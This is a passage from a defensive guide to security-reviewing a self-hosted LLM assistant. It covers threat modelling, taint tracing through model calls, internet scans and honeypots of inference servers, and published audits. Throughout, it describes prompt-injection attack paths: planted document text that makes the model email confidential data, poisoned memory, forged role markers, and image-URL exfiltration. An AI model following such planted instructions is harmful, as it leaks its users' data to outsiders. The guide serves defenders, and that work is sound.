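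A more precise rule is to treat the model's output as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in its input. If a prompt contains the system prompt, an employee's question and one paragraph from a subcontractor, the reviewer treats the answer as if the subcontractor could have written it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach in software that tracks data automatically. The software labels each input by its source and attaches all the labels to the output, which the paper calls conservative merge. An answer is also as confidential as the most confidential passage in its input.

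Each passage in the index should keep the trust level of whoever wrote it, not of the employee who saved it. If an employee asks the LLM to summarize a subcontractor's report and saves the answer in a shared folder, the indexing program can record it as a staff document, even though the subcontractor may have influenced every sentence.

**The email tool.** A request from the model to send an email deserves no more trust than the passages in the prompt. The firm would not let a subcontractor choose the recipient and text of an email sent from its account, so something other than the model has to check both before the email is sent.

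**Stored memory.** The firm's application puts earlier parts of a conversation back into the prompt when an employee continues it. An instruction planted in a document and retrieved on Monday can therefore still affect an answer on Thursday, even if someone deleted the document in between. Assistants that keep notes across conversations are more exposed. Bishop Fox gives the example of a travel-booking agent that reads altered text in a vendor's file and from then on treats that vendor as the company's preferred one.

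**The answer page.** A browser will run any web code it receives from the firm's own site, no matter who influenced the text. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), a paper on servers that offer tools to models, cites several studies in which a model's output triggered long-known types of flaw, including SQL injection, in the software that received it. The firm's page passes this part of the review because it displays answers as plain text, without web code or images from other sites.

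The rule is deliberately pessimistic. Reviewers can use it to identify which checks the design needs, but not to estimate how likely a given passage is to change a given answer.

### Looking for threats on the map

Once the map is drawn, the reviewer needs a systematic way to identify what could go wrong. The oldest list of threats in common use is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in the 1990s. Its letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering (altering data), repudiation (denying an action when no record can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For each element of the diagram, the reviewer considers the threats that apply to that kind of element. For example, the arrow from the office network to the inference server is open to spoofing because any machine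 can act as the application, and to denial of service because any machine can use up the server's capacity. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study that found STRIDE time-consuming and prone to missing threats.

Shostack, who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 as a counterpart to STRIDE for the parts of a system that use a language model. The name is an acronym of eight threats, which are applied to the firm in the right-hand column.

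| Threat | A question for the engineering firm |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Who can get text into the model's input? |
| Hallucination | What happens if the assistant invents a load limit? |
| Anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person) | Does anyone rely on the model to keep a secret because the system prompt tells it to? |
| Non-explainability | Could the firm establish why the assistant sent a particular email? |
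| Training issues | Who trained the model, and could anyone have planted bad data? |
| Over-reliance | Which actions follow from an answer without a person checking it? |
| Missing security engineering | Are there logins, permission checks and updates around the model? |
| Biases | Would a slanted answer about a supplier or job applicant do harm? |

Shostack intends the list to prompt discussion, not to categorise findings. It doesn't cover defences, or any threats that matter only to organisations that train models. He recommends using STRIDE for the whole system and adding PHANTOM-B for the model and the software that calls it.

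Microsoft starts with what the owner wants to protect. Besides data and passwords, its list of assets includes users' safety, their trust in the answers, and the integrity of the prompt's instructions and of an agent's actions. The owner also decides which actions the system must never perform. The engineering firm might forbid the assistant from sending a client's drawings to anyone outside the project, and the reviewer can then search the map for any route that would allow it.

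The choice of method affects what a reviewer finds first. STRIDE leads quickly to Findings A (a missing login) and B (a missing permission check). PHANTOM-B leads straight to Finding C but covers the other two mostly under "missing security engineering", which Shostack calls a catch-all. Microsoft's approach leads to B and C through the harm they would cause, but could miss A if nobody counts the server's computing power as an asset. Microsoft and Shostack also include mistakes that involve no attacker, such as staff relying on a wrong answer. A security review can record these, but the report should make clear that they are not attacks.

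Microsoft also advises setting priorities by impact alone and using likelihood only to choose the response. It argues that a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day in a global service. That reasoning is weaker for a firm whose staff ask 500 questions a day, where such an event would happen about once in five and a half years. A better reason for the firm to be wary of low frequencies is that an attacker can choose the wording and keep trying, so the rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the rate under attack.

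### Whether ordinary diagrams are enough

Specialists disagree about whether a data flow diagram can represent an application built around a language model. Shostack says it can, and that such diagrams "don't even require extension" for models or the servers that connect them to tools. Dandy, who writes for Shostack's company, also keeps the method in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, but she accepts that boundaries are "fuzzier" with language models and that nobody can treat one like a traditional database.

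Bishop Fox is more doubtful and claims that STRIDE breaks down for AI agents, but its examples support a narrower conclusion. In the first, a booking assistant only looks up approved vendors and travel profiles in an internal database. Replacing it with an ordinary program would barely change the threats, so STRIDE is sufficient. In the second, the assistant also deals with outside vendors and an approval system. For this one, Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO, a framework by the researcher Ken Huang that divides an AI system into seven layers, from the model up to the other agents and services the system deals with. The engineering firm's assistant resembles the second example because it reads outsiders' text and can send email.

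Microsoft likewise holds that the new attack surfaces "do not map cleanly to classic threat models". Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues assume that methods like STRIDE are insufficient but do not test this. They compared three methods designed for AI systems on the email-reading system described above. The methods identified noticeably different threats, and all gave limited help with the software supply chain and human error. A reviewer who follows only one method should therefore compare the result with a separate list, such as OWASP's.

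Much of the disagreement is about the list of threats, which critics mostly want to lengthen. Few of them have abandoned the data flow diagram. All three methods in that comparison use some form of it, and one adds elements for prompts and pre-trained models. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks on AI agents, but still works from the usual diagrams. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* also adapts STRIDE to systems with language models and works from a data flow diagram.

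The firm's map supports Shostack on notation, because ordinary arrows are enough to show the route in Finding C if the reviewer draws a separate arrow for each source of text in the prompt. A single arrow labelled "prompt" from the application to the model would hide the subcontractor's part in it. Neither side has published a controlled comparison of reviewers mapping the same application with and without the extra notation. Both also have a commercial interest in their answers, since Shostack sells training in threat modelling and Bishop Fox sells security testing.

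### Tracing data through a model call

The least-trusted rule assumes that every piece of text in the prompt can affect the output. Two related studies from 2026 tried to measure when that is true.

Taint analysis tools mark data from an untrusted source and follow it through ordinary code to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as a database command. They cannot trace data through a call to a language model, because what the model does with its input depends on its weights and there is no code to read. The tool must then either stop tracking the data or assume that every input reaches the output.

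*Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this break the boundary between natural language and programming language. Its method, PRISM, compares an input with the model's output and describes the relationship with one or more of 25 labels in 8 groups. The groups include copying, rewriting, summarizing and reducing the input to a decision such as yes or no. Four labels mean that the input did not reach the output, because the model ignored it, refused, or lacked the context or the ability to use it. PRISM treats an input as harmless only if all its labels are among those four.

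The researchers developed the labels on 8,119 input-output pairs from open-source Python programs. Real inputs were unavailable, so an AI agent inferred a plausible value for each from the surrounding code and ran the prompt. Three language models then labelled every pair. Their agreement was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. About 7% of the inputs had no effect on the output.

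For the security test, human reviewers examined 353 combinations of an input and a dangerous operation, and judged that an attacker who controlled the input could reach the operation in 110 of them. A review that assumed every input gets through would find all 110 but raise 243 false alarms. Going by its published accuracy rates, PRISM's best version found about 103 and raised about 39 false alarms. The paper's error analysis gives 17 misses and 17 false alarms, which doesn't fit those rates. The type of output made a large difference. Attackers could reach the operation in 52 of the 61 combinations where the model wrote code, but in none of the 11 where it wrote a general summary.

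A second test used six published flaws in the AI assistant OpenClaw, each before and after it was fixed, and PRISM also classified all 12 cases correctly. Twelve cases are too few to support much confidence, and the test included only flaws that the researchers could still reproduce on two particular models.

A more basic limitation for a security reviewer is that the labels only describe what a model did with ordinary text. A model may ignore a passage about paint colours but obey an attacker's instruction put in its place. In the security test, an attacker could exploit 4 of the 30 combinations labelled "Ignored", although some of these may have had other labels too.

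Sightline examines the model's internal attention instead. Most language models are transformers, which pass information between positions in a text through attention, a set of numbers for how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. Xu, Li and colleagues proved that a small change to an input can affect a transformer's output only through attention to that input. They also proved that the amount of attention doesn't show whether the model used the text, since a model can attend strongly to text it never uses, and text that receives very little attention can still decide the answer. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use. Its threshold can be set so that Sightline misses no more than a chosen share of real flows on average.

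The researchers tested it on 4,918 inputs for each of four open-weight models, using programs from 2,103 groups of related code repositories not used in training. It scored between 81 and 87 out of 100 at separating used from unused inputs. On three of the models it beat the best of seven existing methods by 4.5 to 6.2 points, but on the fourth its lead over the two closest was too small to be conclusive. With the threshold set to miss 1% of real flows, it correctly dismissed 44% to 66% of the inputs that had no effect. It also detected all 476 flows in a separate test where the researchers planted a distinctive value and could see it in the output.

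Sightline suits self-hosted applications because the owner has the weights and can read the attention directly. Recording the attention added about 2% to one model's answer generation time. The 1% is an average and holds only for calls that resemble those used to set the threshold. The errors also cluster. On one model, a threshold set to miss 5% of flows missed 10% among the answers the model was most certain of. As with PRISM, software inferred the input values and language models supplied the reference labels.

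Attackers have a strong incentive to write text unlike the calibration data. In a replay of attacks on an AI agent, a policy based on Sightline's labels blocked all 34 harmful actions. This is encouraging, but the attacks came from an existing benchmark, and nobody had designed them to deceive Sightline. Sightline also isn't independent evidence for PRISM, because the two studies share two authors and a labelling method.

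The figures suggest that the least-trusted rule is less overcautious than it looks. In the Sightline data, only 12% to 14% of inputs did not reach the output, so the rule was correct for the other 86% to 88%. Dismissing about half of the unused inputs removes only 5% to 9% of all inputs. A reviewer should therefore keep the rule when deciding where a design needs a check. These tools are more useful for choosing which of many routes to test first.

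### From single threats to attack paths

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses attack–defence trees to show which threats an attacker has to combine, which a list of threats doesn't show. The root of a tree is the attacker's goal and the branches are the steps towards it, with possible defences attached to the steps they would obstruct. Where the attacker can choose between steps, the difficulty is that of the easiest one, and where several are necessary, it is that of the hardest.

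Their case study is an assistant for patients and doctors that can read health records and call outside services. They drew its data flow diagram, identified eight security boundaries and built attack trees for three goals: manipulating treatment, leaking records and blocking access to them. To estimate how easy each step is, they used the scores of similar published flaws. The prompt injection path started at 3.89, almost the maximum on their scale. Protecting every way into the prompt reduced the score to 1.62, while filters on the prompt alone reduced it to 2.22. Adding the filters and human approval to those entry-point protections left the score at 1.62, because the calculation uses only the hardest necessary step.

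Nagaraja and Bahsi's study is detailed, but they modelled the assistant only on paper, and nobody attacked it. They also assumed the benefit of a filter in their calculation. Most of their paths had an overall severity of about 7.5 out of 10, and they caution that equal scores do not mean equal risks. The trees are more useful for showing which steps an attack needs than for their scores.

At the engineering firm, the path behind Finding C has five necessary steps:

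1. An outsider sends a document with hidden instructions, and an employee saves it in a shared folder.
2. The indexing program adds its text to the index.
3. An employee asks a question that retrieves the passage.
4. The model follows the instructions and asks to send an email.
5. The email tool sends it to the outsider's address without asking anyone.

Blocking any one of these steps would break this path, so the reviewer can discuss with the firm which step is easiest to block reliably. The documents, code and interviews show that every step except the fourth is possible.

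### What the design can prove

A reviewer can prove from the design, without statistics, that a check is missing. If the search function never receives the user's identity, it cannot apply that user's permissions. The reviewer can also prove that a route is available, as with the email tool, whose code accepts any address. Tools can automate some of this work. *xDECAF* (2026) presents an open tool that checks a labelled data flow diagram against written rules. If a rule forbade any flow of client documents to an outside party, the tool would report the email route as a violation.

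These proofs apply only to the code and settings that the reviewer read. A firewall elsewhere on the network might have blocked the inference server's open port, so the reviewer confirmed Finding A by sending a request to the live server. Proving that no route exists is much harder because it requires a complete map. The firm's design document omits the email tool, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that the assistant could not send data outside.

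The design also cannot show how often the model will follow a planted instruction. The map looks the same whether the model obeys every time or once in a thousand attempts, because the rate depends on the weights, the sampling settings, the wording of the instruction and the rest of the prompt. At this stage, the entry for Finding C should therefore claim only what the reviewer has established:

> Text from a document in the index can reach the model together with confidential passages. The email tool sends any message to any address the model supplies, without approval. The reviewer established this from the test copy's code and settings, but does not yet know how often the model follows instructions in a document.

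## What internet scans show about self-hosted deployments

A reviewer can find an inference server with no login by reading its code and settings, but needs outside data to know how often other organisations make the same mistake and how often attackers look for it. Researchers have collected this data by scanning the public internet for servers that anyone can reach and by setting up decoys that record who contacts them. A reviewer can use the results to decide what to check first and to judge how likely an attack is, provided the figures describe systems like the one under review.

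### The main scans

Most of the studies start with FOFA, Shodan or Censys, which are search engines for machines connected to the internet. These services regularly contact public addresses and store the replies. Researchers search the stored replies for signs of a product, such as its usual port or page title, and may then contact the machines directly.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA in April 2025 for 15 products and found 320,102 services. Almost half were copies of Ollama, a free inference server. The researchers sent requests without a login to a sample of each product. Of 384 Ollama servers, 309 (80%) answered, but only 2 of 381 copies of Open WebUI did.

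For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for Ollama over 293 days, recording 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines with a public address). About 48% of the hosts reported support for tool calls. SentinelLABS takes this as a sign that they are connected to other software, but the evidence doesn't establish that. Reported support shows only that a model can generate tool calls, and the researchers could not see from outside whether a host had any tools.

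*Exploring and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities in Self-Hosted LLM Services* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, a program that finds self-hosted services and tests them for weaknesses. In August 2025, the researchers used it on 16 platforms, with 71,249 targets and 307 endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts one kind of request). Of the targets that responded, 75% accepted requests without a login.

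A reviewer should not cite the 75% as the share of self-hosted systems that lack a login. Only about 25,000 of the targets were live and distinct, and 54% of those responded. The 75% is a share of the targets that responded, which is about 41% of live targets. The test was also easy to fail, because one valid answer at any endpoint was enough, and a sign-in page counted as a valid answer. Open WebUI and Dify, a platform for building LLM applications, made up about nine-tenths of the failures. But when the researchers checked the web interface itself, it opened without a login on only 35 of 4,448 responsive Open WebUI targets and on none of the Dify ones.

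### Missing logins by product

Rates for individual products are more useful. In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr reports another scan, run in 2026 by the security company Intruder, which looked for web addresses containing names such as "ai" or "llm". The first three products in the table are inference servers, and the rest are front ends or tools for building applications. Liu and colleagues' figures for Open WebUI and AnythingLLM count only web interfaces that opened without a login.

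| Product | Hou and colleagues, 2025 | Liu and colleagues, 2025 data | Marr, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 309 of 384 (80%) | 421 of 1,811 (23%) | 1,652 of about 5,200 (32%) |
| llama.cpp | 36 of 353 (10%) | 90 of 644 (14%) | – |
| vLLM | 10 of 362 (3%) | 0 of 6 | – |
| Open WebUI | 2 of 381 (0.5%) | 35 of 4,448 (0.8%) | 24 of about 12,000 (0.2%) |
| AnythingLLM | – | 48 of 238 (20%) | – |
| Flowise | – | – | 92 of about 2,650 (3%) |
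| Langflow | – | – | 25 of about 300 (8%) |

All three studies found missing logins far more often on Ollama than on Open WebUI. The products' defaults explain much of this. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but it has no login to protect it if someone changes that setting. According to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026), Ollama's developers have repeatedly declined to add one and tell owners to put a separate program that checks passwords in front of it. LeakIX found 12,269 open servers, which it takes as evidence that few owners do so.

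The studies disagree about the size of the Ollama problem, partly because they counted different things. Liu and colleagues excluded the many replies that were errors or blank pages. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the 2025 study, reports that Ollama answered over 35% of requests, compared with 80% of servers in the earlier version. Most of that gap probably comes from counting requests instead of servers, since averaging the earlier version's results over its 12 endpoints gives 32%.

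### Why counts of one product differ

Published counts of Ollama servers range from about a thousand to several hundred thousand. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts on a single day in September 2025, about an eighth of the SentinelLABS total. The SentinelLABS total includes every host that appeared at any time in 293 days, and 36% of those appeared only once. Its 7.23 million observations average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each reachable host roughly once a day, the two studies found similar numbers of hosts open at any one time.

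Servers that offer tools to models come and go just as fast. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 41.6% of them disappeared between scans about 72 hours apart.

Search engines also keep old entries, and FOFA's results go back nearly a year by default. When Liu and colleagues searched it for Ollama, it listed 384,588 entries, but they could retrieve only 9,999. Of these, 1,959 were live. After they removed duplicates, 1,811 remained, and 421 of those answered without a login. If the 9,999 entries were typical, the whole list contained about 16,000 open servers.

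Some hosts are decoys. Censys found that more than half of its 21,100 hosts were in one Amazon network, where over 70% of hosts offered 49 or more services each. No host at Hetzner, a German hosting company, offered more than 26. An ordinary server has little reason to run so many services, but running them helps a decoy attract every kind of attacker. Removing hosts with more than 45 services left about 10,600. Censys then sent two harmless questions to each remaining host, and about 1,500 answered at least one. A writer could therefore describe 21,100, 10,600 or 1,500 servers as "exposed" on that same day. The smallest figure undercounts servers without a login, since a server may fail to answer because it is slow.

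The number of exposed servers found can depend heavily on the search engine. In September 2025, Cisco found only 1,139 Ollama servers through Shodan, while Censys showed some 20,000 online. When insecurestack repeated the Shodan search in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, it returned over 25,000. While insecurestack argues that better indexing cannot explain this 22-fold rise, the Censys count suggests that indexing explains most of it. CyberDesserts' *Inside the Scanners Hunting Exposed AI Infrastructure* (2026) compared Shodan with Censys in May 2026 and estimated 25,000 to 30,000 servers, which would mean growth of roughly 20% to 40% since September.

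### What decoy servers record

A decoy server, or honeypot, has no real users, so anyone who contacts it is scanning, exploring or attacking. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four Ollama honeypots for 84 days from June to September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. They recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses.

About 79% of the requests were only for the software version or the list of models. Another 19% were sent to a model, mostly sums, greetings and other simple tests of whether it worked. Nearly 4,000 were attempts to change the models on the server, mostly by downloading new ones, but the download requests came from only 45 IP addresses. A few visitors tried to read files, including password files, or to install cryptocurrency miners.

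The decoys had no real model behind them, so visitors who wanted a working one may have given up early. Elzer and colleagues saw no indirect prompt injection, but the decoys also had no document index, so this result doesn't show how common attacks like Finding C are.

The number of requests is a poor guide to the number of attackers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 80,469 came from two addresses over eleven days. GreyNoise believes those sessions came from a professional attacker compiling a list of targets, and it attributes a smaller campaign to people who were probably security researchers. A group of seven addresses, probably a commercial or research scanner, sent 76% of the traffic to a decoy that CyberDesserts ran for 72 hours.

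Many visitors seem to want free use of a model. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) interprets the title question, which kept appearing in honeypot logs, as a search for open models to use, "not necessarily to exploit them". Other visitors go further, and Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes intruders who installed mining programs on its decoys and searched for the keys to paid model services. Wiz and GreyNoise sell protection against such attacks, but the university study recorded the same kinds of attempts.

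### Choosing what to check first

When time is short, it makes sense to start with weaknesses that are common in similar systems and quick to check. For a self-hosted LLM application, the reviewer should first check whether the inference server requires a login and which machines it accepts connections from.

The review should check for default passwords next. Liu and colleagues found 358 Dify installations whose database accepted connections from the internet, and 217 of them (61%) still used the default password. Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* also warns about default keys in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to several model providers. One visitor to Zenity's decoys tried 40 access keys, including a well-known default. Open WebUI installations rarely lack a login, but checking takes a minute, so it is still worth doing.

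Small samples can make a product look safer than it is. None of the six live vLLM servers in the LENS study answered without a login, but if 30% of all vLLM servers were open, a sample of six would still contain no open ones about 12% of the time. Liu and colleagues also asked volunteers to install the latest version of six products by following online tutorials. The volunteers' copies of vLLM and Ollama generated text without a login, while the front ends refused such requests. For a reviewer checking a product's default behavior, this small test is better evidence than the scan.

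### Judging likelihood for Finding A

A statement about likelihood must distinguish whether a weakness is present from whether someone will exploit it. Base rates from scans help estimate whether it is present only until the reviewer tests the system. The engineering firm's inference server has already answered a request without a login, so the reviewer knows the weakness is present, whether 23% or 80% of other servers share it.

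Honeypots help with the second question, but only for servers on the public internet. If the firm's server were public, the reviewer could reasonably write that strangers would probably find it within days and try to use it. Censys listed six of the 13 services on the CyberDesserts decoy within 72 hours.

The firm's server is reachable only from the office network, so neither the scanners nor the visitors to those decoys can contact it directly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports the same gap in its data, since search engines may miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks. Scans of public hosts cannot show whether private servers lack logins less often, because their owners are more careful, or more often, because their owners rely on the network to keep strangers out.

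An attacker would first need a machine on the office network, perhaps an employee's infected laptop. To judge how likely that is, the reviewer needs to find out from the firm who can join the network, how often staff machines have been infected, and whether the server's logs contain requests that did not come from the application. The honeypot studies still help describe what an intruder might do next, such as use the model for free or replace it. They also show that moving the server to an unusual port would give little protection, because about 80% of the AI-specific probes that CyberDesserts recorded went to ports other than the usual ones.

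The reviewer might write:

> Any machine on the office network can use the inference server without a login. The IT manager said that the firewall blocks connections from the internet. Censys and Shodan listed no inference server at the firm's public addresses on 12 November 2026, which is consistent with this but does not prove it. An attacker would therefore need access to a machine on the office network, which has about 90 staff machines and is closed to visitors. Honeypot studies show that strangers regularly search the internet for open inference servers. The studies' figures do not apply to this server, but an attack would become much more likely if the firm opened it to the internet.

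Looking up the firm's addresses in a search engine sends nothing to the firm's machines, and anyone may cite a published scan. Running a new scan requires permission, like any other test. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about LENS on their project page.

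## What published audits and security advisories show

Internet scans mostly show whether a server responds to requests without a login. Finding flaws deeper inside an application usually requires reading its code or testing it with an account. An audit report lists everything the reviewers found in a product during a fixed period. A security advisory describes a single flaw, usually under a CVE number from the public catalogue of software flaws. Reviewers can use both to decide where to look and to see how others write up a finding.

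### Trail of Bits on Gradio 5

Gradio is an open-source library for putting a web page in front of a model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, maintains Gradio and hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it in July 2024, before the release of version 5. The review took four engineer-weeks, according to Trail of Bits' *Application security assessment* (2024).

Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* describes a review divided between the Gradio server, which runs on the user's own machine, and the sharing service, which makes a local page reachable from the internet. The reviewers began each part with a list of questions. They asked whether an attacker could read any file on the server, bypass its login or make it send requests to the internal network, and whether anyone could guess a share link. Listing these questions lets readers see what the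 reviewers looked for as well as what they found.

Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) lists 27 findings: 8 of high severity, 1 medium, 11 low, 6 informational and 1 undetermined. The table covers the eight high-severity findings.

| Finding | Cause | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Gaps in the checks on requests from other websites | Take over the account of a signed-in user who visits a malicious site |
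| 3 | The server fetched any web address a user supplied | Read pages on the internal network |
| 10 | The server accepted any type of file, including web pages containing code | Run code in another user's browser |
| 11 | Weak encryption between the user's server and the sharing service | Read and alter traffic they could intercept |
| 13 | A setting could change if requests arrived at the right moment | Redirect users and steal their files and conversations |
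| 16 | Several page components could return files they should not | Read files on the server |
| 19 | A configuration error exposed a management interface | Control the machine that directs all shared traffic |

None of the eight high-severity flaws depends on how a model behaves, so they would be just as serious in an application without one. Some apply only under certain conditions. Findings 11 and 19 affect people who use share links, and findings 1 and 2 matter when the owner has turned on Gradio's login. An organisation that copied "eight high-severity flaws" into its own risk register could easily overstate its risk.

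Finding 3 later became a public advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2024-47167* (2024). The title gives the type of flaw, server-side request forgery (making a server send requests on an attacker's behalf), and the exact input that triggers it. The text explains who is affected, identifies the function at fault and describes the harm, so an engineer can find the faulty code and a manager can see why the repair matters.

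The Gradio team encrypted the sharing connection, deleted old code from the sharing server and added automatic security checks to its development process. Trail of Bits reviewed the fixes before the release and was confident that they dealt with every reported issue. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) still acknowledges that nobody can prove there are no flaws.

Other researchers found more flaws. In the month of the audit, GitHub Security Lab (2024) reported that outsiders could run code in Gradio's automated workflows and gain write access to its repository. Trail of Bits had also examined the workflows but reported different weaknesses. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-63* (2026) describes a flaw that is not among the audit's 27 findings and that affects every version from 4.16.0 until 6.6.0, including Gradio 5. On some applications with a Hugging Face login button, the server put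 its owner's access token into the visitor's session cookie. Tenable's *Gradio* warns that any remote attacker who could reach such an application could steal the token.

Trail of Bits' earlier *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), which covers safetensors, a library for storing and loading model weights, shows why readers need the counts as well as the summary. The summary refers to "significant flaws", but the table beside it lists no high-severity findings, three medium, three low, three informational and one undetermined. A second table sorts the findings by category, and nine of the ten concern data validation. This breakdown is more useful to the developers than the total, because a systematic change to how the library checks its input might prevent several of the problems.

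### Four hours on each of 25 projects

In late 2024, Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, carried out a much broader review of 25 popular AI projects, including Ollama, llama.cpp and Flowise. Alpha-Omega funded the work and the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) supported it. Both bodies work on open-source security. The reviewers spent four hours reading each project's code, or 100 hours in all, which is less than Trail of Bits spent on Gradio alone.

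They found ten AI-specific vulnerabilities and reported them privately to the developers. Their published account omits which project had which flaw, how severe each was and whether anyone fixed it. This protects users from attackers, but an organisation running one of the 25 projects cannot tell from the account whether it has a problem. The three worked examples are more useful.

In the first, an application joined messages into one string, with markers to show which came from users and which from the system, but it didn't remove those markers from users' own text. A user could therefore type markers that closed their message and opened a system message, and the model would receive the next words as an instruction from the developers. Unlike most prompt injection, this comes from an ordinary coding error, which developers can fix by stripping or escaping the markers. At the engineering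 firm, the reviewer should check that the application does this for retrieved passages as well as for questions.

Two other flaws came from downloading training data or model input without checking that it was the expected data. An attacker who took over the hosting site could have replaced the data. Korczynski and Korczynski found no project among the 25 that verified the signatures, checksums or origin of such data.

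In the last example, which resembles Finding C, an application let users upload documents and ask a model about them. A malicious document could make the model give harmful health advice or leave out what the other documents said. The auditors could demonstrate the harm but couldn't identify a faulty line of code. They traced the problem to the design, which accepted untrusted files and had no protection against them. An entry for Finding C can likewise describe its root cause as an attack path that the design leaves open.

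The audit also covered development practices. Nineteen projects ran no static analysis tool, which searches code for likely security flaws without running it, and 16 had no policy telling outsiders how to report a flaw. Twenty relied on components with known vulnerabilities, though in a few cases most of these were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy. A reviewer can check the same points in a few minutes for each product in an application. The results help the reviewer decide which products to examine more closely, but they don't prove that a product is unsafe.

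### Applications and inference servers

*Security in the Wild* (Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu) examined 50 security advisories published on GitHub up to June 2025. Of these, 21 concerned applications built around a language model and 29 concerned inference frameworks, the software that loads and runs models.

The applications mostly had familiar web flaws. Six were server-side request forgery, five let an attacker store code that would run in another user's browser, and five involved missing or faulty access checks. The researchers classed three flaws as specific to language models because of their effects, such as exposing private chats or the key to a model service, but conventional weaknesses in access control caused all three.

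Ten advisories described ways to crash or overload the frameworks, and seven described ways to run an attacker's code. Common causes were memory errors and unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding program objects from data without first checking that the data is safe. The paper's abstract also emphasises dependencies, but the researchers confirmed only two cases caused by a third-party component. Many of the other causes are uncertain because 15 of the 29 advisories gave no standard category of weakness.

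The framework figures also come mostly from one product, the inference server vLLM, which accounts for 18 of the 29 advisories. Another 9 are for llama.cpp and 2 are for an Amazon toolkit. The difference between applications and frameworks is still plausible, because applications handle web requests and user accounts while frameworks handle memory and large binary files. But we can't tell from the study how often either kind of flaw occurs in other inference servers.

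The researchers also identify model files as a means of attack. A model file describes its own contents, such as the number and size of its weight tables. A framework that does not check this description may read or write outside the memory it allocated, and an attacker can exploit that with an altered file to crash the server or run code. The engineering firm's reviewer confirmed only that the live server and the test copy used the same files, so this risk remains open.

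In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) of the security company Cyera report ten such low-level flaws in llama.cpp, which also runs inside Ollama and many desktop applications. The flaws fall into familiar classes: using memory after releasing it, arithmetic that exceeds the largest number a variable can hold, and reading past the end of a block of memory. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, which leave much of the work of preventing these errors to the programmer.

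Two of the ten flaws affect llama.cpp's web server when the owner turns on a feature that unloads an idle model to save memory. The server can release the model while a request is still using it. Tokarev and Itach could make the server read from an address they controlled, but did not go on to run their own code on it. When they last checked, on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws, including these two, had no official fix. They published their own patches and advise owners to leave the feature off wherever the server accepts untrusted requests. If the engineering firm used llama.cpp with this feature on, Finding A would be more serious, because any machine on the office network could send such requests.

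Tokarev and Itach describe CVE-2026-7482, a flaw Cyera had earlier found in Ollama, as a critical memory leak that can be exploited without logging in. "Memory leak" can mean that a program fails to release memory and eventually runs out, or that it reveals the contents of its memory to an outsider. The flaw's nickname, Bleeding Llama, suggests the second meaning. A reviewer whose client runs Ollama has to get the cause, the affected versions and the fix from the full advisory before writing a finding.

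### What NVIDIA finds in finished applications

Advisories cover products that many organisations install. In October 2025, NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses before release, described three problems it kept finding in complete applications.

Some applications run code written by the model to draw charts or analyse data. An attacker can then use prompt injection to choose what the server runs. NVIDIA recommends that the application work out what the model is asking for and match it to a list of permitted functions. If the application has to run new code, it should do so in a sandbox with no access to the rest of the system.

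**Weak permissions on the document index.** NVIDIA finds indexes that are slow to copy permission changes, as well as over-shared folders and indexes that drop permissions, as in Finding B. A test will miss the delay if the accounts' permissions stay the same throughout. The engineering firm updates its index once a night, so even after it fixes Finding B, an employee who loses access to a file in the morning might still retrieve passages from it that afternoon. The reviewer can check for this by asking a question, withdrawing the account's access to the file, and immediately asking again.

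NVIDIA also warns about who can add text to an index. If an assistant searches someone's email, anyone who knows the address can get text to the model by emailing them. Blocking outside email would make the assistant much less useful, so NVIDIA suggests letting users choose whether a search includes documents from outside the organisation.

**Answers displayed with active content.** An injected instruction can make the model include an image in its answer, with private text appended to the image's web address. When the browser fetches the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server without the user clicking anything. Researchers have known about this since 2023. Applications can load images only from approved sites, show the full address of every link or display plain text. The engineering firm's page displays plain text, which closes this route but not the one through the email tool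 in Finding C.

NVIDIA has assessed dozens of applications but gives no counts, so its list doesn't show how common each problem is. The list still fills a gap in the advisory record, because two of its three problems often arise from how an organisation connects its own files, accounts and tools, and faults in a firm's private code normally get no CVE number. Even a thorough search of the public databases would not reveal Finding B or Finding C.

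### The same missing check in Open WebUI

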